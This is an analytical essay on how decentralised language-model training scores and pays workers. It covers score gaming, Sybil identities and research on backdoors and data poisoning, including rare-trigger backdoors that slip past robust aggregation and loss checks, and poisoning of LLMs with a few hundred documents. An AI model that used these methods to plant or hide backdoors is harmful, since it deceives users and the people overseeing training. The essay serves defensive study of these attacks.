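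Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, both equal to 1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2)$ and a step size of 1. Workers A and B each propose to reduce $x$ by 0.8, while worker C proposes to reduce $y$ by 0.8. Each update alone lowers the loss by 0.48, which is its score. Averaging A with B also lowers the loss by 0.48, so B adds nothing. Averaging A with C lowers it by 0.64, even though B and C have the same individual score.

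Each additional worker helps less, even when all the workers are honest and have different data. In the earlier example of a true gradient of length 1 with noise of squared length 29, averaging 15 updates lowers the loss by 0.085, and averaging 30 lowers it by 0.090. The 15 extra workers would score as well individually as the first 15, so the coordinator cannot tell from the scores that it has recruited more workers than it needs.

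Measurements from real training support this. DiLoCo is a training method in which groups of machines train separately for many steps and then share pseudo-gradients. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Eight groups therefore achieve about what 5.3 groups' worth of compute would achieve without the split. Redundancy is probably not the only cause, because the groups' models also drift apart between exchanges.

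Comparing the loss of the average with and without each worker errs in the opposite direction. Removing either A or B from their average changes nothing, so both score zero even though together they produced the whole gain. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging a worker's added value over every order in which the workers could have joined. Under this rule, A and B score 0.24 each, and A and C score 0.32 each when those two work together. But with 15 workers, an exact calculation requires measuring the loss of 32,767 combinations in every round.

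Gauntlet chooses its top workers by their individual ratings, so it doesn't reward a worker for adding something the others lack. Competition may make this worse, because workers will copy any way of choosing data or setting the learning rate that earns high scores. The workers in the average will then start to make the same errors, which averaging doesn't remove. AutoBANT searches for the best combined update, so it accounts for overlap between updates, but its search can overfit the evaluation data.

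### The case for letting workers deviate

Gauntlet's designers expect and want workers to optimise for the score. Lidin and colleagues contrast their approach with checking whether a worker performed an exact prescribed computation, which leaves no room to improve on that computation. The organisers of the larger runs also paid workers based only on an analysis of their compressed pseudo-gradients, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025).

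The best evidence for this view is Gauntlet's simulation, in which the worker that used twice as much data came first. Doubling the data halves the variance of the gradient noise, which improves both the single score and the average. In this case, rewarding a higher score also rewards improving the model. But the simulation doesn't include a worker that sacrifices later progress for gains in the next round, or one that picks data to resemble the test. It shows that useful extra work can raise the score, but doesn't establish that a high score means the work was useful.

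Participants responded to the incentive. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated guide to the network where the 1.2-billion-parameter run took place, warns newcomers that the standard software isn't good enough to keep a place and that success takes heavy customisation. In TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*, a trade report on a 2026 discussion, the project's founder Sam Dare recalls that participants experimented, attacked the system or optimised it in unexpected ways. His lesson was "Don't fight your miners", by which he meant that organisers should design incentives that make useful work the best strategy.

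In practice the organisers still had to intervene. Covenant AI could not measure exactly how many tokens each worker processed, because workers sent only pseudo-gradients. It typically noticed when workers became faster and then shortened the time allowed per round. Shorter rounds speed up the whole run and make token estimates more reliable, but they also remove part of the advantage a worker gained by improving its software. A worker that expects this has less reason to work on speed and more reason to look for other ways to raise its score.

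The guide from Learn Bittensor describes participants who sought rewards without doing the work. Some copied, and others earned a high rating with good updates, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards while the rating stayed high. This exploits how slowly the rating changes, not the loss score itself.

Other organisers on the network have drawn a harsher conclusion from similar behaviour. ORO Agents' *How we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism* describes a contest for shopping software rather than gradient training. The contest's organisers argue that detection alone can't stop cheating when cheating pays better than building, and they moved the deciding round to hidden problems. After the 72-billion-parameter run, the Templar project started a contest for efficient training code. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*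 explains that validators run each entry on standard hardware and measure its efficiency directly. The project destroys 95% of the tokens set aside for participants, and all of them if it detects any gaming.

These accounts show that participants optimise for rewards and sometimes cheat, but none documents a worker that raised its loss score with updates that made the final model worse. Such a worker would be hard to catch because the coordinator would see only good scores.

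### What the Templar-1B loss curve can show

The most interesting public evidence on this question is the loss curve of Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Lidin and colleagues compared it with the curve of a model they trained centrally with AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter. The central run simulated 15 workers with 400,000 tokens each per round, which comes to 120 billion tokens over 20,000 rounds.

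Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the baseline's in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants processed more data or optimised their updates in other ways, such as tuning local settings to improve the loss "instantaneously". They present both as signs that the incentive worked. More data would help the final model, but given the short-horizon result, settings tuned for an immediate fall in loss may not.

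The token estimate is too wide to show whether extra data explains Templar-1B's lead. Lidin and colleagues estimate that Templar-1B used 100 to 200 billion tokens in total, or 0.8 to 1.7 times as many as the baseline. If the average always contained 15 updates, each update represents about 330,000 to 670,000 tokens. At the lower end, Templar-1B used less data than the baseline over the whole run, though it could still have used more in the first half. At the upper end, extra data could easily explain the lead.

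The two runs also used different optimisers. The baseline used AdamW, while Templar-1B's workers used DeMo, which sends only the largest components of a transformed gradient and saves the rest for later rounds. Lidin and colleagues note that DeMo roughly followed Adam's progress in earlier experiments, but there could still be a modest early lead within a rough match. They also took the baseline's settings from the paper that introduced DeMo, and a different learning rate might have made AdamW faster at the start.

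| Possible cause of the early lead | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Workers processed more text | Token counts for each worker and round |
| Workers tuned settings for the next round | Workers' learning rates, and a rerun that uses them |
| DeMo starts faster than AdamW | A DeMo run with 15 cooperating workers and 400,000 tokens each |
| The AdamW settings were too cautious | A baseline with a tuned learning rate |

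The shape of the curve doesn't show which of these causes is responsible either. Short-horizon tuning would produce a lead that appears only early, but the same lead could equally come from extra data that participants stopped processing later, or from a general flattening of both curves that made any difference harder to see. The finished models performed about equally on benchmarks, so a large lasting benefit or harm is unlikely, though small effects that cancel out are possible. There is also only one run of each kind.

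To find out whether Templar-1B's lead at the halfway point would last, the organisers could have taken both models at round 10,000, trained each on the same data with the same falling learning rate, and compared the results. If Templar-1B was ahead only because its workers had already damped the noise, the baseline would have caught up as its own noise disappeared. A remaining lead would have meant that the workers had made more lasting progress, whether through more data or better settings.

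## Harm that average loss does not register

A worker might plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot answer dangerous questions when the prompt contains a secret word. Such a worker has good reason to do useful training too, because this gets its updates into the average.

### One example in a million

If planted behaviour affects a fraction $p$ of the evaluation data and raises the loss there by $h$, the average loss rises by $ph$. For example, an update that raises the loss on one example in a million from 3 to 13 raises the average by 0.00001. If the same update also contains honest training that lowers the average loss by 0.001, its score is still 99% of what the honest training would receive alone.

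The coordinator can't measure a difference this small. With a spread of 0.05 between examples and a sample of 10,000, the standard error is 0.0005, which is fifty times the effect. Bringing the effect up to two standard errors would take about 100 million examples. A sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing the rare example, so in 99% of rounds the planted behaviour doesn't lower the worker's score. When the example does appear, the loss on it cancels the gain from the honest part of the update, and the result looks like an ordinary unlucky score.

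If the attacker invented the trigger phrase, $p$ is zero and no sample is large enough, however late the coordinator draws it.

Harm shows up in the average when an attack targets a large share of inputs. *SparseFed* (2021) describes an attack that changed a model's answers on 500 of 10,000 test images and cut test accuracy by up to 5%, the share of images it targeted. A coordinator would notice a drop of that size, but a backdoor that targets far fewer inputs can still be useful to an attacker.

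### Passing an accuracy check

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies a check much like the loss score. The coordinator applies one worker's update to the shared model and measures accuracy on validation data. It rejects the update if a model built from all the other workers' updates is more accurate by more than a set margin, which is 10 percentage points in the paper.

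Ten workers trained a small network to recognise items of clothing in greyscale images. One malicious worker tried to make the network classify a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker, and enlarged its update so that averaging with the other nine wouldn't dilute it. When it trained only for this goal, its update did so much damage that the check would have caught it in every round. When it also trained on its ordinary data, its update passed in 10 of 15 rounds. When it put more effort into the ordinary task, it avoided detection in almost all rounds. The shared model still misclassified the sandal with high confidence and performed well on other images.

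The 10-point margin was generous, and accuracy is a coarser measure than loss, so a coordinator that ranked updates by loss might have caught more malicious ones. But a strict limit also rejects honest updates that happen to do badly, and an attacker can respond by doing more honest training. Comparing updates with one another worked no better. Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. With median aggregation, the model gave the wrong answer with nearly 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

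### Backdoors in federated learning

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single worker can plant a backdoor in the shared model if nobody limits the length of its update. In one experiment, 100 workers trained on CIFAR-10 images, and the coordinator picked ten of them per round. A malicious worker that took part in one round made the model label cars with an unusual feature, such as racing stripes, as birds almost every time, without changing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor gradually faded as the honest workers continued training.

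In a second experiment, about 80,000 participants trained a model to predict the next word. Eight malicious participants were enough to make the model complete a chosen sentence with the attacker's word half the time. Attackers who could only tamper with their training data needed many more participants. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results give 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000.

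Some backdoors lasted much longer than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest workers overwrite a backdoor faster when its trigger resembles their own data. A backdoor with a rare trigger would therefore be harder for the coordinator to find and slower to disappear.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) built on this with inputs that are natural but very rare. In its main example, the attacker wanted the model to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no such planes, so a coordinator that tested updates on CIFAR-10 images would have had no way to detect the change.

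Wang and colleagues tried five defences: a limit on update length, Krum, MultiKrum, the geometric median, and a little noise added to the model. An attacker that took part in every tenth round and kept its updates within the normal length got past all five. Attacking less often only made the backdoor take longer to form. When honest workers held half of the rare pictures with correct labels, the attack was weaker but still fairly strong.

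Krum did stop a simpler attacker, but it also never accepted an update from any honest worker with correctly labelled pictures of the same planes. A filter for unusual updates can't easily distinguish a backdoor from an honest update by the only worker with data on an uncommon subject.

None of the five defences measured loss. Scoring by loss would have admitted the honest workers' unusual updates if those updates also helped with ordinary images, but it would have admitted the attacker's updates for the same reason.

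### A few hundred documents

These experiments used small models, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few bad examples can also affect large language models, despite the vast amount of text they are trained on. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

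With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or 1.6 in a million. That is close to the rate in the arithmetic above, so even an evaluation sample drawn from the poisoned corpus would rarely have contained the trigger.

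Souly and colleagues also resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model kept writing in English when the trigger was missing or slightly different.

The experiments didn't involve untrusted workers, but they are relevant to how much protection averaging gives. If workers send plain gradients from batches of equal size, averaging them gives exactly the gradient of the combined batch. Poisoned text in one worker's batch then has the same effect as poisoned text anywhere in the combined batch. With pseudo-gradients from many local steps, this is only approximately true, so the number of poisoned documents needed could differ.

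An attacker may not need to be a worker. If it plants documents in a public corpus, honest workers will train on them and submit updates that carry the backdoor, and the coordinator will have no dishonest worker to find.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence from decentralised training. One participant planted triggered behaviour in a 1-billion-parameter model with a negligible effect on validation loss, and later safety training only partly removed it.

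### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a better test could always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have built in a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

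Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two versions of the result, which differ in what the inspector can see.

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector has | The model's answers to any inputs it chooses | All the weights and the training data |
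| Proof covers | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features |
| Proof assumes | Secure digital signatures are possible | Certain problems about lattices or graphs are hard to solve |

The black-box proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model contains such a check and changes its answer when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagree would amount to forging a signature. The two models therefore have practically the same loss on any evaluation data a coordinator could collect.

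The white-box proof is stronger but applies to a much narrower setting. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer, which training then does not change. Training a large neural network adjusts all its layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that.

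The results show that a coordinator cannot infer the absence of a backdoor from good results on test data, but they don't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. An inspector may well find one that an attacker planted by ordinary training on poisoned text, and the black-box construction isn't designed to hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights. Both proofs also assume the attacker controls the whole model, whereas a worker in a shared run contributes one of many updates to a network whose structure it can't change.

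### Bias below the noise

A worker can also do harm gradually. Suppose 20 workers send gradients whose noise in some direction has a standard deviation of 1, and four of them add a bias of 0.5 in that direction. The bias shifts the average by 0.1 per round, less than half the standard deviation of the average's noise, which is 0.22. But the shifts always point the same way, so they add up to 10 after 100 rounds, while the noise partly cancels and its standard deviation grows to only about 2.2.

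Honest gradients oppose the drift once it raises the loss. If the loss has curvature $\mu$, they balance the bias when the model is $0.1/\mu$ away from its best value, which leaves an excess loss of $0.005/\mu$. The lasting error is therefore larger when the loss is less curved. If the drift affects only rare behaviour, the honest workers' data may contain almost no examples that produce an opposing gradient.

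Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the problem affects every rule that combines gradients without keeping track of who sent what in earlier rounds. If a fraction $\delta$ of the workers is Byzantine and honest gradients have variance $\sigma^2$, there are problems on which any such rule keeps an error of at least a constant times

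$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however long training runs. This includes Krum, the median and the trimmed mean.

Distinguishing attackers from honest workers with unusual data can require memory of what each worker sent in earlier rounds. Suppose a model has one parameter $x$. Most workers send the gradient $x$, which moves the parameter toward 0, but in each round about a tenth send $x - 10$. Those workers may be attackers, or every worker may be honest and have a one-in-ten chance each round of drawing an unusual example. If all are honest, the true gradient is $x - 1$ and the best value is 1. Unlabelled gradients look the same in both cases. A rule that tracks each worker across rounds can distinguish them, because attackers are the same workers every round, while the honest workers who draw unusual examples change.

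Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is momentum, which here means each worker sends a running average of its gradients. If the average keeps 90% of its old value each round, independent noise shrinks to 23% of its original size, but a constant bias does not shrink. A bias that starts at half the size of the noise ends up 2.2 times as large as the noise, so a robust rule is much more likely to remove it. They prove that training converges when workers use momentum and the coordinator uses a suitably robust rule.

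The proof holds only if the same workers are Byzantine in every round. If the attackers can change from round to round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification, but a permissionless run by definition doesn't do this.

A coordinator with trusted data is better off than the theorem suggests, since in the example it could measure the loss at 0 and at 1. But the loss score can still miss a small bias. If an update has an aligned part of length 1 and a sideways bias of 0.1, and the curvature is 1 and the test step is 0.1, the bias lowers the score only from 0.095 to 0.09495. Gauntlet's ratings don't solve this, because they track how well a worker's updates scored and not the direction of their bias. A worker whose updates score well keeps its high rating even if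 they all have the same slight bias.

### Testing each class separately

The coordinator can detect some hidden harm by measuring the loss separately for each class or type of text. Suppose an update raises the loss by 0.1 on a class that makes up 1% of the data. The overall average rises by only 0.001, which a small gain elsewhere would cancel. A sample of 10,000 has 100 examples from the class. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across those examples, the class average has a standard error of 0.005, and the rise of 0.1 is 20 times as large.

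More tests also mean more false alarms. With 20 workers and 100 classes, the coordinator makes 2,000 comparisons per round. With an alarm threshold of two standard errors, it would flag about 45 harmless results each round. A threshold of four standard errors would reduce this to about one every 16 rounds and still easily catch the update in the example.

*Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) reports a small experiment in which two workers gave one class of images the label of another. The shared model's overall accuracy moved by only 0.06 percentage points, but the change was clear in the confusion matrix. Random wrong labels lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

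*FedVal* (2023) applies the idea in a defence that scores workers on the coordinator's validation data and tries to keep performance fair across labels. It needs only a limited number of validation examples, but its scores depend on averages over all workers' updates. The paper acknowledges that one colluding worker could shift the average so that small attacks by others get through. *FLShield* (2023) measures how each update changes the loss on each class and reports success against general sabotage, swapped labels and backdoors.

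The rarest class limits how precise these tests can be. *VARS-FL* (2026) compared two validation sets for a system that recognises 15 classes of network traffic. The full set had 110,407 examples, but a set with equal numbers from each class could have only 2,250, because the rarest type of attack had just 150 examples. An honest worker can also score poorly if the coordinator has no examples of the kind of data it specialises in. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) points out that loss and accuracy depend heavily on the validation set, and proposes also comparing how the workers' models reach their decisions.

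For a language model, the coordinator would have to choose the categories itself, such as code, mathematics and individual languages. Scoring each category separately can then reveal an update that harms the model's performance in Portuguese, but not a backdoor with a secret trigger, which does not worsen the score in any category.

### Limits on length and averaging

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single-round attack depended on making the malicious worker's update about 100 times its natural length, so that it outweighed all the others. Scaling all updates to a common length prevents this. Wang and colleagues report that earlier work had largely stopped such attacks by limiting the length of updates and adding a little noise. Wang and colleagues' own attacker got around both defenses by keeping its updates within the limit and taking part repeatedly.

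Averaging also dilutes a backdoor. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment, one worker in ten added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the target picture to its data without enlarging its update, and the shared model did not learn the wrong label at all. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may also vanish over later rounds as the model forgets it. Both effects are strongest when honest workers have examples that contradict the backdoor, and weaker when the trigger is rare. An attacker that takes part in many rounds can also renew the backdoor.

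Limiting the length of each update and averaging it with many others therefore forces an attacker to spread the harm over many rounds. That may be little obstacle in a run that lasts many thousands of rounds and pays workers to stay.

### Auditing the finished model

The organisers can try to remove backdoors without finding them first, for example by training further on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 more steps of clean training weakened the backdoor slowly, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned text had been spread through training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that further training can fail completely, because any network can be rewritten as a slightly larger one that gives the same answers and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. The rewritten network has an extra layer, so the proof doesn't directly apply to a worker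 that can only adjust existing parameters.

Another defence against backdoors is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers over several noisy copies. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the data, this neutralises any backdoor whose trigger is a change much smaller than the noise. An attacker that knows the noise level can use a larger change, and adding more noise to counter it makes the answers less accurate. A secret phrase in a prompt isn't a small numerical change, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to language models.

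The organisers could also audit the training itself. In *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025), a worker declares the data and settings it used for a training step. The auditor repeats the step for the last layers only and compares the resulting weights, which takes about a third as long as the original step. In tests on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the audit detected attacks that poisoned as little as 10% of a batch. But the worker has to follow a declared recipe exactly, which rules out the freedom that Gauntlet's designers want workers to have. The audit also can't help if the poisoned documents are in the prescribed corpus, because an honest worker would have trained on them too.

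## One operator with many identities

A loss score contains no information about who sent an update, so it can't show that several workers are Sybil identities of one operator. The operator can use these identities to gain more weight in the average that changes the model and to collect several payments for one piece of work.

### Why a coordinator can't count operators

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers networks without a central authority to vouch for participants. The only direct way to tell two identities apart is to set them a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a limited time. But participants' resources differ, so an operator with ten times the minimum hardware can pass as ten participants. If every faulty operator can run ten identities, a system that tolerates faults in 30% of its identities tolerates only 3% of operators being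 faulty.

The coordinator also has to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, an operator can use the same hardware to pass one test after another, with no limit on the number of identities. Training could serve as a simultaneous test, because Gauntlet's workers must all submit within the same short window, and computing ten updates separately takes ten times as much work as computing one. But an operator can copy one update ten times with hardly any extra work, so the test only works if the coordinator can tell whether each identity did its own training. Lidin and colleagues list as one of Gauntlet's problems that a participant may register several times and upload identical updates.

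### Outvoting honest workers

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that an attack may need only two identities. Ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The attacker's identities trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s. The finished model classified 36% of 1s as 7s when the attacker had one identity and 96% when the attacker had two. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two identities were enough because only one honest worker had images of 1s.

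A coordinator that tested each update on all ten digits would probably have noticed the damage. But even with a loss test, the number of identities matters if the coordinator discards a fixed number of updates. Zeno's guarantee requires the number of discarded updates, $b$, to be at least the number of faulty ones, $q$. If registration is free, an operator can add enough identities to push $q$ above any fixed $b$. Suppose the coordinator discards 12 updates, eight workers are honest, and the operator registers 40 identities that all send faulty updates. The coordinator then keeps 36 of the 48 updates, and at least 28 of those are faulty, however badly they score.

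The coordinator can avoid this by fixing the number of updates it keeps. If it keeps $K$ and $h$ workers are honest, the condition $b \ge q$ becomes $K \le h$. The factor in front of the noise term in Zeno's bound becomes

$$\frac{h(h-K+1)}{K^2},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of false identities. The coordinator then needs only a safe minimum for the number of honest workers. However, the theorem behind this bound fails for small evaluation samples, and extra identities make the problem worse by giving the operator more chances to score well by luck. The best of 1,000 worthless updates scores 3.24 standard deviations above zero on average, compared with 1.87 for the best of 20. Scoring 1,000 updates also takes almost 50 times as much computation as scoring 20.

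Gauntlet averages a fixed number of updates, but duplicates can still take places from other workers. If five of the 15 places go to copies of one update, one operator supplies a third of the average. The copies share the same noise, so the average is as noisy as one from about six independent workers instead of 15. This harms the model even when the copied update is good.

### Gauntlet's squared shares

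Gauntlet gives each worker a score $s_p$, which is its rating multiplied by the factor for training on assigned data. The worker's share of the payment is

$$x_p = \frac{(s_p - s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k - s_{\min})^2},$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score of any worker. Lidin and colleagues chose the square to discourage participants from splitting their resources. They would rather have someone with ten GPUs use all ten to produce one strong update than register ten weak workers.

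Suppose the lowest score is zero and an operator with one identity scores $s$, which gives it a weight of $s^2$ in the formula. If the operator splits into ten identities that each earn a tenth of the score, their total weight is $10 \times (s/10)^2 = s^2/10$, a tenth of the original weight. But if all ten submit the same strong update and each scores $s$, their total weight is $10s^2$, ten times the original.

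The operator's share rises less than tenfold because the total weight grows too. With nine honest workers of equal score, one identity receives 1/10 of the payment and five duplicates receive 5/14, or 36%. Each honest worker's share falls from 10% to 7%. A higher exponent would not change these figures, because all the paid scores are equal. The exponent therefore deters splitting but not duplication.

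Splitting a worker's resources equally among identities can be profitable if scores fall slowly as resources shrink. Splitting into ten is profitable whenever each part keeps more than $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of the full score. In the earlier example with curvature 1 and a true gradient of length 1, suppose one GPU's update has noise of squared length 29. At a test step of 0.05, one GPU scores 0.0125 and ten GPUs working together score 0.045. Each part keeps 28% of the full score, so splitting is unprofitable. A shorter test step penalises noise less, which brings the scores of noisy and clean updates closer together. At a step of 0.02, the scores are 0.014 and 0.019, so each part keeps 73% and splitting multiplies the total weight by more than five.

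These calculations assume that payment follows the loss score directly, but Gauntlet bases its ratings on finishing orders, so the link is looser. Ten weak updates may each earn much more than a tenth of the full rating if they beat most rivals, or less if they usually lose. Duplicates in the same match can't all finish first, so their ratings may settle slightly below that of a single identity. But each duplicate can also push honest workers down a place. The simulation by Lidin and colleagues doesn't show how large these effects are, because it used three workers with different training set-ups and no duplicates.

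Subtracting the lowest score from every score gives an operator another way to profit from extra identities. Suppose three workers score 10, 8 and 6, so their shares are 80%, 20% and zero. If the middle worker registers an extra identity that scores zero, the three shares become 50%, 32% and 18%. The middle worker earns more because lowering the minimum brings the other workers' shares closer together. Gauntlet may make this easier, since in the Covenant run a worker received a negative score if its update helped random data more than its assigned data. Measuring scores from a fixed zero point would remove this incentive.

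Under a linear payment rule, an operator neither gains nor loses by splitting work across identities. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each worker trains only some layers of the model and earns a fixed amount for every backward pass, the part of a training step that computes gradients. Ten identities that each do a tenth of the work earn the same total as one identity that does all of it. To catch false claims, validators rerun part of a randomly chosen worker's training and compare the results. This check also prevents workers from improving on the prescribed computation, which Gauntlet allows.

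Quinque and colleagues also propose a way to trace unusually high losses to particular workers, based on which workers handled each training sample. The method assumes that workers in different layers don't coordinate, which would be false if one operator had identities in several layers. They tested the idea only in a toy model and left it out of the first release.

### Paying for the further fall in loss

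Gauntlet scores every update from the same starting model, so two copies of an update both receive full credit. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, proposed paying participants in sequence instead. Each participant changes the published model, starting from the previous participant's version. At the end, the coordinator reveals the test data. A participant who changed the model from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$ earns $L(w_{t-1}) - L(w_t)$, the fall in loss on that data, or owes money if the loss rose.

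When the coordinator adds up these payments, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[L(w_{t-1}) - L(w_t)\right] = L(w_0) - L(w_T).$$

The coordinator therefore pays only for the total improvement, regardless of how many identities took part. An operator that lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 under one identity earns 0.2. If it uses one identity to lower the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 and another to lower it from 2.9 to 2.8, each identity earns 0.1 and the operator still earns 0.2.

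Submitting the same model again earns nothing, but submitting the same update again moves the model further, and the copy earns the resulting reduction in loss. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$ and a starting point of $x = 1$, an update that reduces $x$ by 0.8 earns 0.48. A copy then moves $x$ to −0.6 and earns −0.16, because the loss rises. If the update reduces $x$ by only 0.1, the original earns 0.095 and the copy 0.085. The operator could have earned the same total of 0.18 under one name by reducing $x$ by 0.2.

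Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, adapted the method for participants who contribute training data or model updates. They state that participants gain nothing by creating false identities. They also consider how a provider of test data could take part under another name, choose wrong labels, submit contributions that fit them, and win honest participants' deposits. To prevent this, they require the provider to commit to the test data in advance and reveal a random tenth of it before anyone contributes.

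### Who comes first

Sequential payment depends on the order of the updates. If two honest workers each propose to reduce $x$ by 0.8, the first earns 0.48 and the second loses 0.16, although their work is equally good. Gauntlet's workers all compute their updates from the same shared model, so the coordinator would have to impose an order. Ordering by arrival time would favour workers with fast connections and reward anyone who could see another worker's update and submit a copy first.

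Choosing the order at random removes the advantage of speed but restores the advantage of having many identities. If an honest worker and a copier each submit the same update once, each has an even chance of coming first. If the copier submits it under four identities, its chance rises to four in five.

### Damage, repair and deposits

Sequential payments balance only if participants who raise the loss pay what they owe. Suppose each identity deposits 0.1 and can't lose more than that. One identity raises the loss by 0.5 and forfeits its deposit. A second identity then restores the old model and earns 0.5, so the operator who controls both has made 0.4 without improving the model.

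Abernethy and Frongillo therefore require a deposit that covers the largest possible loss. In their regression example, the deposit is proportional to the distance that the participant moves the model. For a language model, the coordinator would have to cap the loss or limit how far an update can move the model. Abernethy and Frongillo also suggest giving early participants vouchers so they don't have to risk their own money, but if registration is free, one operator could claim many vouchers.

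Harris and Waggoner wanted to offer a large reward, $B$, without asking everyone to deposit that much. Their scheme limits the loss to between 0 and 1, takes a deposit of 1 from each participant and repeats the payment calculation $B$ times. Anyone whose balance falls below 1 drops out. The next calculation compares each remaining participant's model with the previous remaining participant's model, or with the starting model if there is none.

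The deposit covers any loss from one repetition but not the total from all of them, and an operator can exploit the difference. In the table, the operator controls both the participant that damages the model and the one that repairs it, while an honest worker contributes in between. The model's loss starts at 0.5.

| | Damaging identity | Honest worker | Repairing identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after its contribution | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
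| First payment | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Second payment | dropped out | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Later payments | dropped out | dropped out | 0 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

After the damaging identity drops out, the calculation compares the honest worker's model with the undamaged starting model. The honest worker then loses money, even though it lowered the loss on its turn. The operator gains 0.3 and leaves the model no better than before. If deposits covered every repetition, the operator would lose 0.1 each time. So the claim that false identities gain nothing holds for a single, fully funded calculation but not for the repeated version.

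The scheme is risky for the operator, since an honest worker that noticed the damage could collect the reward by restoring the earlier model. But workers can't measure the final test loss while the contest is open, so they may not notice.

Harris and Waggoner also describe a mechanism that needs no test data. Participants deposit money with each labelled example and lose it if the model later disagrees with the label. To stop an operator from reclaiming its own lost deposit through a second account, the mechanism divides lost deposits according to each account's record of accepted examples. Harris warns in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2020) that honest participants can lose their deposits if the mechanism's settings are wrong.

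### Shapley payments and free copies

Paying workers their Shapley values stops their pay from depending on who happens to arrive first, but it still rewards copies, as a random order does. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives an example in which sellers A and B offer identical data and each receives half the payment. If A lists its data a second time, each of the three identical items earns a third of the payment, so A receives two thirds.

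Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full value and prevent gains from replication. The example suggests why. Two identical items earn half the value each. If A copies its item, it owns two of three identical items, so it avoids a gain only if each earns at most a quarter. That leaves at least a quarter of the value unpaid. The market can't reduce only A's payment, because nothing identifies which two items belong to A.

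Their solution multiplies each Shapley value by a penalty that grows with the item's similarity to all the others. In the example, A's payment falls from 0.18 to 0.09 when it adds a copy, so copying no longer pays. But B's payment falls from 0.18 to 0.05 even though B did nothing. A seller willing to lose some income could therefore use copies to drive out a competitor.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes the penalty as heuristic and instead changes how the market defines the value of a group's data. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) considers the Banzhaf value, an equally weighted average of the value a participant adds to each possible group of the others. With two identical items, each receives one half, and with three, each receives a quarter. A therefore receives one half in total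 with or without a copy. A's copy still reduces B's payment from one half to a quarter, a smaller loss than under the similarity penalty.

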